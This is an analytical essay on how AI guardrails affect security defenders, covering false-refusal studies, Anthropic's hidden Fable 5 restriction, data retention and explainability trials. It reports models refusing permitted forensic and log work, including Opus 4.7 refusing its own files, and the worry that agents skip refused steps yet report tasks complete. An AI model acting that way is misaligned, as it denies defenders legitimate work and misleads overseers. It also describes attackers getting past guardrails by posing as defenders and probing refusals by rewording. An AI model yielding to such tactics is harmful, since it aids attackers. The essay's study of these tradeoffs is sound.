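Some of the refusals may have been reasonable. In one example from the paper, a student asked Llama for a "sprayer" that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train "our cyber athletes". This is close to the attack on the accountant's company. Students in the competition might need such a tool for practice, and the researchers know this student was harmless, but Llama did not have that information.

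The study also doesn't establish how much the refusals hurt the teams. The researchers say they compared each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which could have given some indication, but the paper doesn't report the result. The study includes no requests from attackers, so it can't show which side the guardrails hinder more. Its main value is showing that false refusals were common enough in 2024 to be worth measuring properly.

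### Why Hugging Face's log was different

Log analysis was the only task that the models in the study never refused, but hosted models blocked it at Hugging Face. The study's method partly explains the difference. Its software sorted requests by keyword and put each one in the first category that fitted, with log analysis last on the list. A request to search a log for signs of a breach would have counted as incident response, and one that mentioned malware would have counted as malware analysis. That left the log-analysis category with requests that mentioned neither, such as how to list yesterday's failed logins.

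Hugging Face's team also had to decrypt parts of the log. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the attacker split up and encrypted payloads to hide them, and that the team used GLM-5.2 to decipher most of them. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered after reproducing the attacker's encryption key. A model doing this work has to analyse the attacker's code, and noze says the guardrails treated working out how an exploit functioned in the same way as launching it.

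The change in guardrails since 2024 may also matter, because a screening classifier can react to the attacker's commands in the log. Hugging Face doesn't say whether such a classifier or the model's own training caused the blocks, so this part of the explanation is a guess. A SOC that tests a hosted model only with clean, simple questions about logs could easily conclude that it will never refuse, so the trial should include a real attacker's files.

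### Measurements on newer models

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. The researchers attacked ten servers, copied the disks and gave the copies to 23 models, along with alerts and scan results. Each model had to reconstruct the attack and plan the repair. This task resembles the work at Hugging Face more closely than the students' single questions do, because the disks contained traces of real attacks.

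Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that failed to produce a report because of refusals. It refused every attempt on one of the ten servers, where a malicious software package had stolen credentials and spread like a worm. The other 22 models have scores for all ten servers, so refusals ruled out one of 230 combinations of model and server. The older Opus 4.6 scored 81.5% for detecting problems on the server where Opus 4.7 refused. A SOC that had switched from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 would have lost a function that worked before.

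Models therefore rarely refused the whole task in this test. But a model that avoided one dangerous file and did everything else would get a lower score, and nobody could tell from the score whether the cause was a guardrail or a lack of skill.

*SecRespond* also gives some idea of how much a defender loses by switching to an open-weight model. Opus 4.7 had the highest average scores, 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning repairs, though these exclude the server it refused. GLM-5.1, an earlier version of the model Hugging Face used, scored 76.3% and 59.2%. The loss looks modest for a team that has the model installed. Alibaba, which makes the competing Qwen models, helped run the test, but its models did not come first overall.

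*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* supports the impression that providers don't block all forensic work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 correctly answered more than 80% of its questions about how malicious code had run, some of which required extracting hidden scripts or taking programs apart. But the questions come from training exercises, which contain less live attack material than the Hugging Face log and so may trigger fewer classifiers.

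Guardrails have a much larger effect on requests for working exploits. Kelly's *GPT-5.6-Cyber Completes 95% of Exploit Prompts Its Base Model Refuses* reports that in OpenAI's internal test of high-risk requests, the model version for vetted defenders completed 95% and the ordinary version 1.5%. Kelly's company sells software for controlling which models a business uses. OpenAI designed the test around requests that ordinary models decline, so the gap doesn't measure the effect on everyday work. But it shows that a defender who needs an exploit to check a repair will get almost no help from the ordinary model.

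Between these extremes, results vary. The AI researcher Andrew Ng describes in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* how his team asked two coding tools to check its own open-source program for flaws. The tool using GPT-5.6 Sol mapped possible attacks then stopped, while the one using Fable 5 tried to switch to a weaker model. The team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3. Brockman at OpenAI had no such trouble with the review of his website. The two anecdotes come from people with opposing commercial interests, and the difference may be due to the product, the code or luck.

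A single false-refusal rate for "security work" would hide differences between tasks. An organisation that mostly sorts alerts might hardly notice the restrictions, while a team that tests fixes with exploits might find the same model useless.

### Refusals in the middle of an agent's task

A student who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues worry that an agent might instead skip the step and report the task as complete. They didn't test any agents, but a simple calculation shows why even a low refusal rate could matter. Suppose an agent handles an incident in five steps, and the model refuses each step with a probability of 12.2%, independently of the others. The chance of at least one refusal is

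1 − (1 − 0.122)⁵ ≈ 0.48

so about 48% of tasks would meet a refusal. At Llama's rate of 6.6% it would be 29% of tasks, and at Claude's rate of 19.5% it would be 66%.

But refusals probably aren't independent. In the Scale AI study, when a model refused a request, it or another model had also refused 32.7% of the ten requests closest in meaning, compared with 12.3% when the model answered. The steps of one investigation have even more in common, because they involve the same log and instructions, and usually the same model. In the extreme case, the model would refuse either all five steps or none. Only 12.2% of tasks would then meet a refusal, but the agent would make no progress on those tasks.

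The recent tests look more like this extreme. Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at one server in *SecRespond* and produced reports on the other nine. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), a test of agents on machine-learning research, Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook its own working files for untrusted outside code that needed a malware check. It then refused to change them, which could block the whole task. The researchers added a note to every agent's instructions explaining that the files belonged to the agent, but Opus 4.7 still refused in one run.

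The calculation can also be wrong in the other direction, because an agent collects more of the attacker's commands as it works. A classifier that reads all of them may be more likely to flag a request at step five than at step one. The 12.2% comes from single requests with no earlier steps.

Whether retrying helps a SOC depends on why the model refused. If refusals were independent, retrying each refused step once would reduce the refusal rate from 12.2% to about 1.5%, and only about 7% of five-step tasks would still fail. If something in the log causes the refusal, resending the log will not help. The agent should instead pass the step to another model or a person, and say so in its final report.

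### Why a claim of authorisation proves little

Attackers can falsely tell a model "I'm on the blue team", although it seems perverse that a student who says this should get less help. CNA reports that in recent breaches attackers tricked models by presenting their requests as legitimate defensive work, and that this has made AI companies wary of relaxing their guardrails. One case was GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Attackers linked to China used Claude against about 30 targets, according to *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*.

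A claim counts in a user's favour only if defenders make it more often than attackers do. About 6% of the students' requests in the Scale AI study contained one. Suppose that 1% of all security requests come from attackers, and that half of the attackers' requests contain a claim because it costs nothing to add. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a request with a claim comes from an attacker is

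0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.06) ≈ 0.08

The claim makes it about eight times as likely that the person making it is an attacker, so a model would be right to be more cautious. But 92% of the people making the claim would still be defenders, so refusing them all would be a poor response unless the request could do serious damage. Of these figures, only the 6% comes from data. If attackers made such claims less often than defenders, the claim would instead make an attacker less likely.

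In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) write that agents "cannot reliably verify legitimate authorization". They tested eight models on attacks against websites. Several models refused to test harmless practice pages because the web address looked real, yet most of the eight almost never refused when the researchers used realistic sites, where caution would have been more appropriate. The models relied too much on superficial clues and rarely investigated their targets. Guardrails like these would obstruct legitimate testers while doing little to stop attackers.

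The researchers suggest that agents should examine the target before deciding whether to attack it. Agents would always agree to attack obvious practice systems and always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power and transport systems. Everything else would depend on context, and the researchers concede that this covers most security work. Their list of forbidden targets is also awkward, because an agent would refuse to help a hospital's own security team, which needs to test its systems as much as any other.

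Better evidence of permission has to come from outside the conversation. Campbell wants systems to treat authorisation as a signal independent of the request's text. For instance, before a model tests a website, the provider could ask the owner to place a code on the site, much as search engines do to confirm who runs it. This would prove control of the target, which an identity check doesn't. It wouldn't help Hugging Face with its log, because log analysis has no target to attack. In such cases the provider has to judge how much harm the answer could do.

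### What the guardrails cost each side

How much a guardrail hinders someone depends on how often it blocks them and how much worse their next option is. Bianco says that state-backed attackers moved to models on their own machines after providers banned them, and that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability. If both claims are right, attackers lose fairly little. He gives no figures for either claim, although the *SecRespond* scores support the second for defensive work.

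Defenders can download the same models as attackers, so better open-weight models make guardrails less of an obstacle for them too. Attackers have an advantage mainly because they can prepare, since they choose when to start and can find a model that will not refuse beforehand. A defender may discover that guardrails block their work only in the middle of an incident, and then need hardware, staff who can run another model, and permission to put company data into it. Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting models is its business. Delangue also mentions the danger of a provider flagging a customer's account during an incident, which could cut off other work that depends on the account.

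Whether safety restrictions hinder defenders more than attackers probably depends on the task. Attackers already know what commands they ran, so they gain little from a model's explanation of an attack log. Someone else could learn from the decoded payloads, but would first have to obtain the log. A guardrail that blocks this work is therefore likely to hinder defenders more. Restrictions on writing new exploits may well hinder attackers more, at least while hosted models are better at this than open-weight ones, because the attacker doesn't already have the exploit.

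This is an argument for narrower guardrails. It gives less support to Delangue's demand for models without restrictions, or to Sacks's view that a task isn't worth restricting if some Chinese model will do it, because the Chinese model may not do it as well as the restricted model could.

### What data would settle the question

Better figures for defenders would be fairly easy to collect. Researchers could send the same real incident files to current hosted models, once with the guardrails on and once with them off, and have people label the answers. They should count open refusals, fallbacks and weakened answers separately, and record how long each model took to produce a correct account of the attack. Providers would have to cooperate, since only they can switch the guardrails off.

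SOCs can collect some of the data themselves. Bianco advises them to monitor how often their models refuse and to plan accordingly. A small trial won't be enough for an agent that works through many steps. If a SOC sends 200 realistic requests and gets no refusals, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, if refusals were independent, an investigation of 50 steps would have about an even chance of at least one refusal.

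Figures for attackers are harder to get. Providers know how many accounts they have blocked for attempted attacks, and could publish how many of these later turned out to belong to defenders, but they can't see what blocked attackers did next. To estimate how much guardrails hinder attackers, testers could attack a practice network with a guarded hosted model, with the option of posing as defenders, then repeat the attack with the best open-weight model and with the hosted model's guardrails off. If the testers did as well with the open-weight model as with the unguarded one, that would suggest the guardrails hardly hinder attackers.

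The most direct test would be an exercise in which attackers try to reach a protected system and a SOC on the same network tries to shut them out. The organisers would run it many times, with and without guardrails on the hosted models, and let both sides switch to open-weight models whenever they wanted. They would measure how far the attackers got before the SOC stopped them. If the attackers got further with the guardrails on, the guardrails would be hindering the defenders more.

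## What proprietary models keep from the defenders who use them

A SOC can measure how often a hosted model refuses requests, but the result may soon be out of date because the provider can change the model and its guardrails. The provider also decides what customers learn about the training data, how much of the model's reasoning they can read, which model answers a flagged request, what happens to their data and what the contract lets them test.

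### Training data and reasoning

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different guardrails. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a 319-page safety document, describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. A defender can't tell from this whether the data included a particular public test. The accountant's employer also can't tell whether it included logs from a payroll program like its own, and has to find out by testing the model on those logs.

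Customers may also see only a summary of the model's reasoning. Suppose a triage agent dismisses the three o'clock sign-in because it assumed the accountant was travelling. A summary that reads "checked sign-in history, found no threat" leaves out the assumption, so the analyst can't correct it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* classifies attempts to extract even the "summarized thinking" as distillation, which is training another model on Claude's output. The full reasoning might help less than defenders hope, because Anthropic found Mythos 5's reasoning denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, and reasoning text isn't always a faithful explanation.

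### Rules and versions that change

The French technology site Begeek reports that Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, complains of inconsistent answers and limits that change almost daily, even inside the programmes for approved users. A researcher at a maker of smartphone components said that outside Anthropic's programme the tools become almost useless once they detect security work. Neither gives figures, and Thompson works in offensive research, which guardrails are meant to restrict more tightly than log analysis. But Anthropic's own announcements show that the rules have changed often.

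The US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its guardrails. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, it added a classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's account, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the classifier gives developers more false refusals while blocking something an attacker could easily do with another model.

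Anthropic then published a list of what Fable 5's security classifiers should block and allow. The list permits log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering (taking malicious software apart to see how it works). Yet Fable was reportedly among the models that blocked this kind of work at Hugging Face in July. Anthropic says any blocks of permitted work are probably false positives, which it accepts as part of a deliberate "safety margin" around dangerous requests. The list is useful for planning, but it covers only how Anthropic intends the classifiers to behave and gives no error rates. Anthropic also warns that the classifiers may change.

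Customers also can't always predict which model will answer a flagged request. The system card said that Anthropic's apps would pass flagged requests to the most recent Opus model. Anthropic's later help page says that biology requests go to Opus 5, but requests about offensive security techniques still go to the older Opus 4.8. The software around a model can change too. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that developers had complained earlier in the year about quiet changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that they said had made it worse.

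Such changes are dangerous in a SOC because analysts may mistake a drop in detection for a drop in attacks. If a triage agent missed 2 of 100 known attacks in June and an update raises that to 10, the analysts receive fewer alerts. They can catch the problem by running the same 100 attacks through the agent at regular intervals, but to test a changed model before relying on it, they need to know when the provider changes it.

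Some changes come with notice. Anthropic announced on its help page *Cyber Verification Program* that from 15 December 2026 the lowest tier of its scheme for approved defenders would no longer accept long-lived API keys, the codes that software uses to identify itself to the model. A SOC that knows the date can update its software beforehand.

### What Fable 5 hid and what it showed

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model's guardrails covered four kinds of request. If a classifier flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic promised in the launch announcement that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs". Anthropic didn't mention the fourth kind there, which was requests about developing advanced AI, such as building the systems used to train large models.

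The system card did mention this restriction. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic contrasted the restriction with those for cybersecurity, biology and distillation, and wrote that it "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. To do this, Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, shift the model's internal signals as it ran, or lightly retrain the model.

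The biology and cybersecurity fallbacks were visible from the start, and the hidden restriction involved no fallback. Some later accounts confused the two arrangements. Tech Jacks Solutions, for example, wrongly says that flagged biosecurity questions fell back silently to Opus 4.8 before 11 June.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been serious. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, the restriction would have weakened the responses to roughly 30% or more of the affected organisations' requests. The real share was probably lower, since organisations that develop AI may well send more requests than most.

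The visible fallback also meant that customers who chose Fable 5 for its skill at security work got little benefit from it. In security tests, Fable 5 performed much like Opus 4.8, because the classifiers passed so much of the work to that model. Anthropic says Fable 5 can help with routine security tasks but that users "should expect high fallback rates".

At launch, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of all sessions involved a fallback, but most users never ask about security. If 2% of sessions concerned security and every one of them triggered a fallback, those fallbacks would still be well under 5% of all sessions. Anthropic's billing rules show that in September its false-positive rates were lower for biology, distillation and AI development than for other categories, so the rate for cybersecurity must have been higher, but Anthropic didn't say by how much.

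A single flagged request can also affect the rest of an investigation. After a fallback in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with the Opus model unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback if the flagged material is still in the conversation, as an attacker's log usually would be. The analyst might do better to start a new conversation for questions that don't need the log.

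Goldman reports that critics of the hidden restriction included AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Ball called the restriction "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised within two days and said that requests flagged for AI development would also fall back visibly to Opus 4.8.

### Visible and broad, or hidden and narrow

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation of why it originally chose invisible safeguards. Anthropic said that visible safeguards "can be probed", so they have to be robust, which takes time. It said it could aim invisible ones more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives.

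Providers have some reason to hide when a guardrail has acted, because attackers then learn less from each attempt. An attacker who sees a refusal can reword the request and try again. If each new wording had a 1% chance of getting past the guardrail, independently of the others, 300 attempts would give about a 95% chance of success. The provider can reduce that chance by also blocking requests that resemble dangerous ones, but this stops more legitimate work.

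For defenders, knowing which answers a guardrail has affected is worth many extra false positives. Suppose a security operations centre sends 1,000 legitimate requests. A visible guardrail wrongly flags 50 of them, while a hidden one wrongly weakens 5 answers. With the visible guardrail, the analysts know which 50 requests to redo with another tool, which takes a little over eight hours at ten minutes each. With the hidden guardrail, they would have to recheck all 1,000 answers to find the weakened ones, which would take about 167 hours. In practice they would probably skip the recheck and act on the five weakened answers, and one missed mail-forwarding rule could leave an attacker reading an accountant's email.

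A team with no other tool might reasonably prefer the hidden guardrail, because it would get 995 full-strength answers instead of 950. The hidden guardrail would also be less of a problem for work the team checks anyway, such as a code repair that has to pass tests.

Hidden guardrails may also mislead defenders more easily than attackers. An attacker can run an exploit and see that it fails, but a defender has no equally simple way to check a search that finds nothing. Once a provider has secretly weakened answers on one subject, its customers have more reason to worry that it might do the same in security work.

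Providers can also discourage probing by telling users that a classifier flagged a request but not which words triggered it, and by watching for accounts that keep trying variations. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its guardrails, Anthropic charges for some blocked requests. However, spotting repeated attempts requires a record of what each customer has sent, which is a problem for defenders with confidential data.

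### Data that has to leave the building

Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Staff can't normally read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something as potentially harmful. Anthropic logs each access, and it deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

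These exceptions matter more to a SOC than to most customers because its logs contain malware and attackers' commands, which an automated system might flag. Records from an investigation of the accountant's stolen login could therefore be more likely than ordinary office work to be seen by a human reviewer or kept for more than 30 days.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that using these models would void a company's zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. Anthropic later offered one. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets a company store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still looks for misuse but sends any warnings to the customer's staff, so Anthropic's employees don't have to read the data. Until the system is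 ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 with zero retention. According to the trade publication The Stack, OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest US banks, so this obstacle could be removed once enough important customers objected. Smaller teams may find it harder to qualify for the interim exemption. The Cyber Verification Program also requires data retention unless an organisation has an exemption.

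Some defenders don't want to send their data to a provider. Paolo Stagno, technology chief at the security company CrowdFense, told reporters that his team uses the leading models for reverse engineering but prefers local models for finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, according to Begeek. He worries that an unpatched flaw could leak through the cloud or end up in a future model's training data. Anthropic says it won't train models on the data it retains for safety. If customers trust that promise, it addresses the worry about training data but not the one about leaks.

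Local models have become a more realistic alternative. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading US models in evaluations by Graphistry and Semgrep, which covered security investigations and finding vulnerabilities. A local model protects confidential data only if the tools it uses also run locally. An agent that looks up every suspicious address on an outside website still reveals part of the investigation.

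### What customers may test

Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. If the accountant's employer wanted to train a small alert classifier on Claude's verdicts, it would have to find out whether Anthropic regards this as competition. Even if the contract allows it, the distillation classifier might flag the large number of similar requests.

Ordinary testing can also look suspicious. A SOC might send hundreds of slightly different versions of the same prompt to check whether a triage agent's verdict depends on how the question is worded. Anthropic describes this pattern as a sign that someone is trying to bypass its guardrails. It reserves the right to narrow or withdraw an approved user's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant must wait seven days before applying again.

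Anthropic has a formal programme for researchers to report ways around Fable 5's guardrails, but for false refusals it offers a feedback button. A contract could explicitly allow customers to test the model's error and refusal rates on their own incidents and publish the results. Small teams could then use larger teams' measurements.

### Products built on a model the buyer can't name

A team that buys a finished product whose model isn't named, such as Microsoft's triage agent, may not know which provider's rules apply. According to second-hand reports of a 2025 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, 42% of SOCs use AI tools without customising them. Even if accurate, that figure doesn't show how many teams face this problem, because a team that doesn't customise a product may still know which model it contains.

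Buyers also learn less about refusals, because when Anthropic blocks a request, it gives the reason to the vendor's software. The vendor can show the reason to the analyst, pass the request to another model, or report only that the analysis is complete. If the vendor uses Anthropic's automatic fallback, the response records the switch to another model, but the analyst sees this record only if the vendor displays it.

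Anthropic lets vendors apply to build a defensive product with loosened guardrails only if their customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. This restriction is probably meant to stop attackers from buying the product to get around Anthropic's checks. But it also prevents an honest buyer from querying the model directly or comparing its raw output with the vendor's report. The buyer can still test the product on known attacks and count how many it catches.

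### Which obstacles could go

Model owners give three main reasons for secrecy: misuse, copying and trade secrets. Fear of misuse justifies hiding exactly what triggers a classifier, but not hiding the fact that it has acted on a particular request. Copying is a real concern, since Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to distil Claude. Axios reports that Graphistry's researchers also suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but they haven't proved it, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios's request for comment. The risk of copying is a reason to withhold detailed reasoning from the general public, but it doesn't explain why a provider would change a model without notice. Trade secrets may justify keeping a full list of training data private, but a provider could still say whether the data included a well-known security test.

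| Obstacle | What closed weights make unavoidable | What the provider or vendor could change now |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed training data | Nothing. A provider could publish its data and keep the weights private. | State which public security tests the training data included. |
| Changing guardrails | Customers can't remove the guardrails or keep an old set. | Announce changes in advance and publish false-refusal rates by task. |
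| Fallback to another model | Customers can't make the chosen model answer. | Label every answer with the model that produced it, as Anthropic's apps do, and let customers choose the fallback. |
| Replaced versions | Customers can't run a version after the provider withdraws it. | Keep numbered versions available for a guaranteed period. |
| Summarised reasoning | Nothing, though showing more makes copying easier. | Show the full text to vetted defenders. |
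| Data leaving the building | Requests must go to a computer the owner trusts with the weights. | Store nothing, or store it under the customer's control. |
| Limits on testing | Customers can't examine the weights. | Permit tests of errors and refusals, and publication of the results. |
| Unnamed models in products | Nothing. | Name the model and version, and pass refusals on to the buyer. |

An owner could reduce even some of the unavoidable problems by installing a sealed copy of the model on a customer's premises. The customer's data would then stay on site, and the owner could agree not to replace the version. But each copy would give thieves another chance to steal the weights, so owners would probably offer this only to a few large customers. A small SOC has more to gain from advance notice of changes and fixed versions, which give attackers almost no information.

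## Do explanations show why a security model fails?

A provider could show vetted defenders a model's full reasoning text instead of a summary, but this would help them little if the text left out the cause of a mistake. Security tools explain their verdicts in several ways, and some reveal much more about the cause than others.

### Four kinds of explanation

A rule trace lists the fixed rules that led to an alert. Suppose a company's software raises an alert whenever somebody signs in from a new device between midnight and 5 a.m. If an attacker does this with an accountant's stolen login, the trace shows that both conditions were met. The trace is always a faithful explanation, because the software only applies its rules. But it doesn't show whether those rules are any good, and an attack that triggers no rule produces no trace.

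A feature attribution divides a model's score among the properties of an event, such as the hour and the device. It suits trained classifiers, which combine many properties in ways that nobody wrote down. Attributions can expose a model that relies on the wrong properties, as Arp and colleagues' malware detector did when it relied on which app store an app came from. But the attribution showed only that the detector used the store, so the researchers had to know already that the store was irrelevant to whether an app was harmful.

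A language model can also write a rationale after its verdict. Analysts can check any facts in the rationale. But the model produces text in order, so the rationale can't have contributed to the verdict. It may still describe the real cause, though nothing guarantees this.

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can contribute to that answer. It may reveal a wrong assumption, for example that the accountant was travelling, but it may leave out something that influenced the answer.

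### Dividing a score between two features

Suppose a classifier gives an ordinary sign-in a risk score of 0.1. An odd login hour alone raises the score to 0.3, a new device alone raises it to 0.2, and both together raise it to 0.8. The attacker who used the accountant's password signed in at an odd hour from a new device, so the score rose by 0.7. An odd hour adds 0.2 to the score if the device is familiar but 0.6 if it is new, so the hour's share of that rise isn't obvious.

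SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, averages over all the orders in which the features could be added. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. If there are n features, and v(S) is the score when only the features in the set S are present, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

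The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't contain i, including the empty set. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the rise in the score when i is added to S. With two features there are only two orders, so each counts for half.

| Order | Rise from the odd hour | Rise from the new device |
|---|---|---|
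| Hour first, then device | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Device first, then hour | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The two values add up to 0.7, the whole rise in the score. Shapley values always add up this way, so they look like a complete explanation.

Explanations show how a model reached its score, but not whether the score is right. If the accountant had bought a new laptop and was finishing the annual accounts at three in the morning, the classifier would again give 0.8, and SHAP would assign the same 0.4 to the hour and 0.3 to the device. An analyst would have to find out who was at the keyboard some other way, perhaps by phoning the accountant. SHAP's explanation also can't include evidence that the classifier never received, such as a new mail-forwarding rule.

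The values also don't show how the features work together. A different classifier might give a score of 0.1 with neither feature, 0.5 with the odd hour, 0.4 with the new device and 0.8 with both. The Shapley values are again 0.4 and 0.3, so an analyst who saw only those values couldn't tell the two classifiers apart. But if the company investigates every score above 0.45, the second classifier would flag an attacker who signs in at night from a familiar device, while the original would give that sign-in 0.3 and let it pass.

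Real classifiers use many more features. Twenty features can form more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the values. Someone also has to decide what counts as a sign-in "without" an odd hour, and a company with night shifts might reasonably choose differently from one without.

### Did explanations improve analysts' decisions?

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners in 2021 and 2022, before language-model assistants were common in SOCs. They showed each person example explanations and asked whether these would help. Sixteen liked similar past cases, 16 liked the history of the file or address in question, 15 liked highlighted features and 14 liked a confidence score. Some wanted to check whether the model was right, while others wanted to understand the attack. Nobody thought a confidence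 score would help them understand the attack.

In interviews, practitioners did not always find rules easier to understand than machine learning, especially complex rules that somebody else had written. One participant tested both by running them on historical data. Another worried that a wrong explanation might convince an analyst that a real attack was a false alarm. The interviews show what practitioners expected from explanations, but not whether explanations changed their decisions.

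*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a similar worry with 167 professional analysts. Bono works at Microsoft, and the trial examined a Microsoft agent that judges emails that employees report as suspicious. Each analyst judged 25 emails. A control group of 52 saw them in random order, with no mention of AI. A second group of 59 started with the emails that the agent considered malicious, but didn't know that an agent had sorted them. The remaining 56, the informed group, saw the emails in the same order as the second group, along with the agent's verdicts, short rationales and a note on its accuracy.

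The agent had made no mistakes on the emails Bono collected, so he added made-up mistakes to each analyst's queue. Each queue showed one malicious email as cleared by the agent and one harmless email as flagged. The malicious email came with a rationale borrowed from a similar harmless email. For instance, a fake Microsoft 365 message came with the rationale for a genuine one.

| Email and agent's verdict | Wrong answers in the informed group | Wrong answers in the control group |
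|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, about 26 of the 56 informed analysts missed it, compared with about 9 of the 52 in the control group. But the informed group raised far fewer false alarms. Of the 20 emails in each queue that the agent had cleared, 19 were harmless, and the informed analysts judged about four more of those correctly than the control group did. By the trial's figures, the agent therefore improved decisions on these emails only if a missed attack is less than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

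The trial can't show how much of this was due to the rationales, because the informed group saw them together with the verdicts. The cleared emails also came later in the informed group's queue, when the analysts may have been less careful. Bono's productivity estimate also combines the effects of verdicts and explanations. Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, but 83% of the gain came from not having to review the emails the agent had cleared.

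Bono concludes that the agent should close the emails it judges harmless, since analysts mostly agree with it. This would save a lot of time, but nobody would then catch the attacks that the agent wrongly clears. The informed analysts caught 54% of these attacks, and the control group, which saw no verdicts, caught 83%. A SOC could instead give analysts a sample of the cleared emails without the agent's verdict.

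Bono also says that analysts didn't simply accept the agent's verdicts that emails were malicious. The informed group accepted 54% of the false verdicts, six percentage points more than the control group's error rate on the same kind of email. With groups this small, the true effect could be anything from 13 points fewer errors to 25 points more, so the trial doesn't settle whether Bono's claim is right.

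*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. They were right 65% of the time with a confidence display, 71% with a short written rationale, 78% with a panel showing what would have changed the verdict, and 82% with a confidence display and an optional rationale. Trust in the tool rose in the same order, from 54 to 78 on a scale of 100.

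These results suggest that the style of explanation affects decisions as well as trust, although each percentage comes from only 96 judgements. Every alert had an explanation, so the study can't show whether any explanation was better than none. The questionnaire measured how much people trusted the tool, not whether they trusted it more when it was right, although Rajhans, who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the trust score a measure of "calibration". Novices sometimes accepted the written rationales without questioning them.

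Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, also occurs outside security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks like their own work. But Bono's participants were professionals whose pay depended partly on their accuracy, and many still missed attacks that the agent had cleared.

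*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research that suggests a reason for the mixed results. Explanations can make people rely too much on AI, but they can also reduce overreliance when checking the answer is much easier than doing the task alone. Checking a written rationale for clearing an email might be slow, even if the rationale is quick to read.

### One SOC's experience with checkable evidence

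*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied the everyday use of an assistant that gathers evidence and drafts a report. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's SOC for 14 months and helped build the assistant. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026.

At first the assistant reported its search results as text. In four weeks the analysts used it on only three tickets, and one analyst insisted on repeating the searches by hand. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages it had consulted, which the model couldn't have made up because it could produce only text. The analysts kept at least some of these screenshots in 95 of the next 105 tickets, and over the last four weeks of the deployment they used the assistant for nearly half of all tickets.

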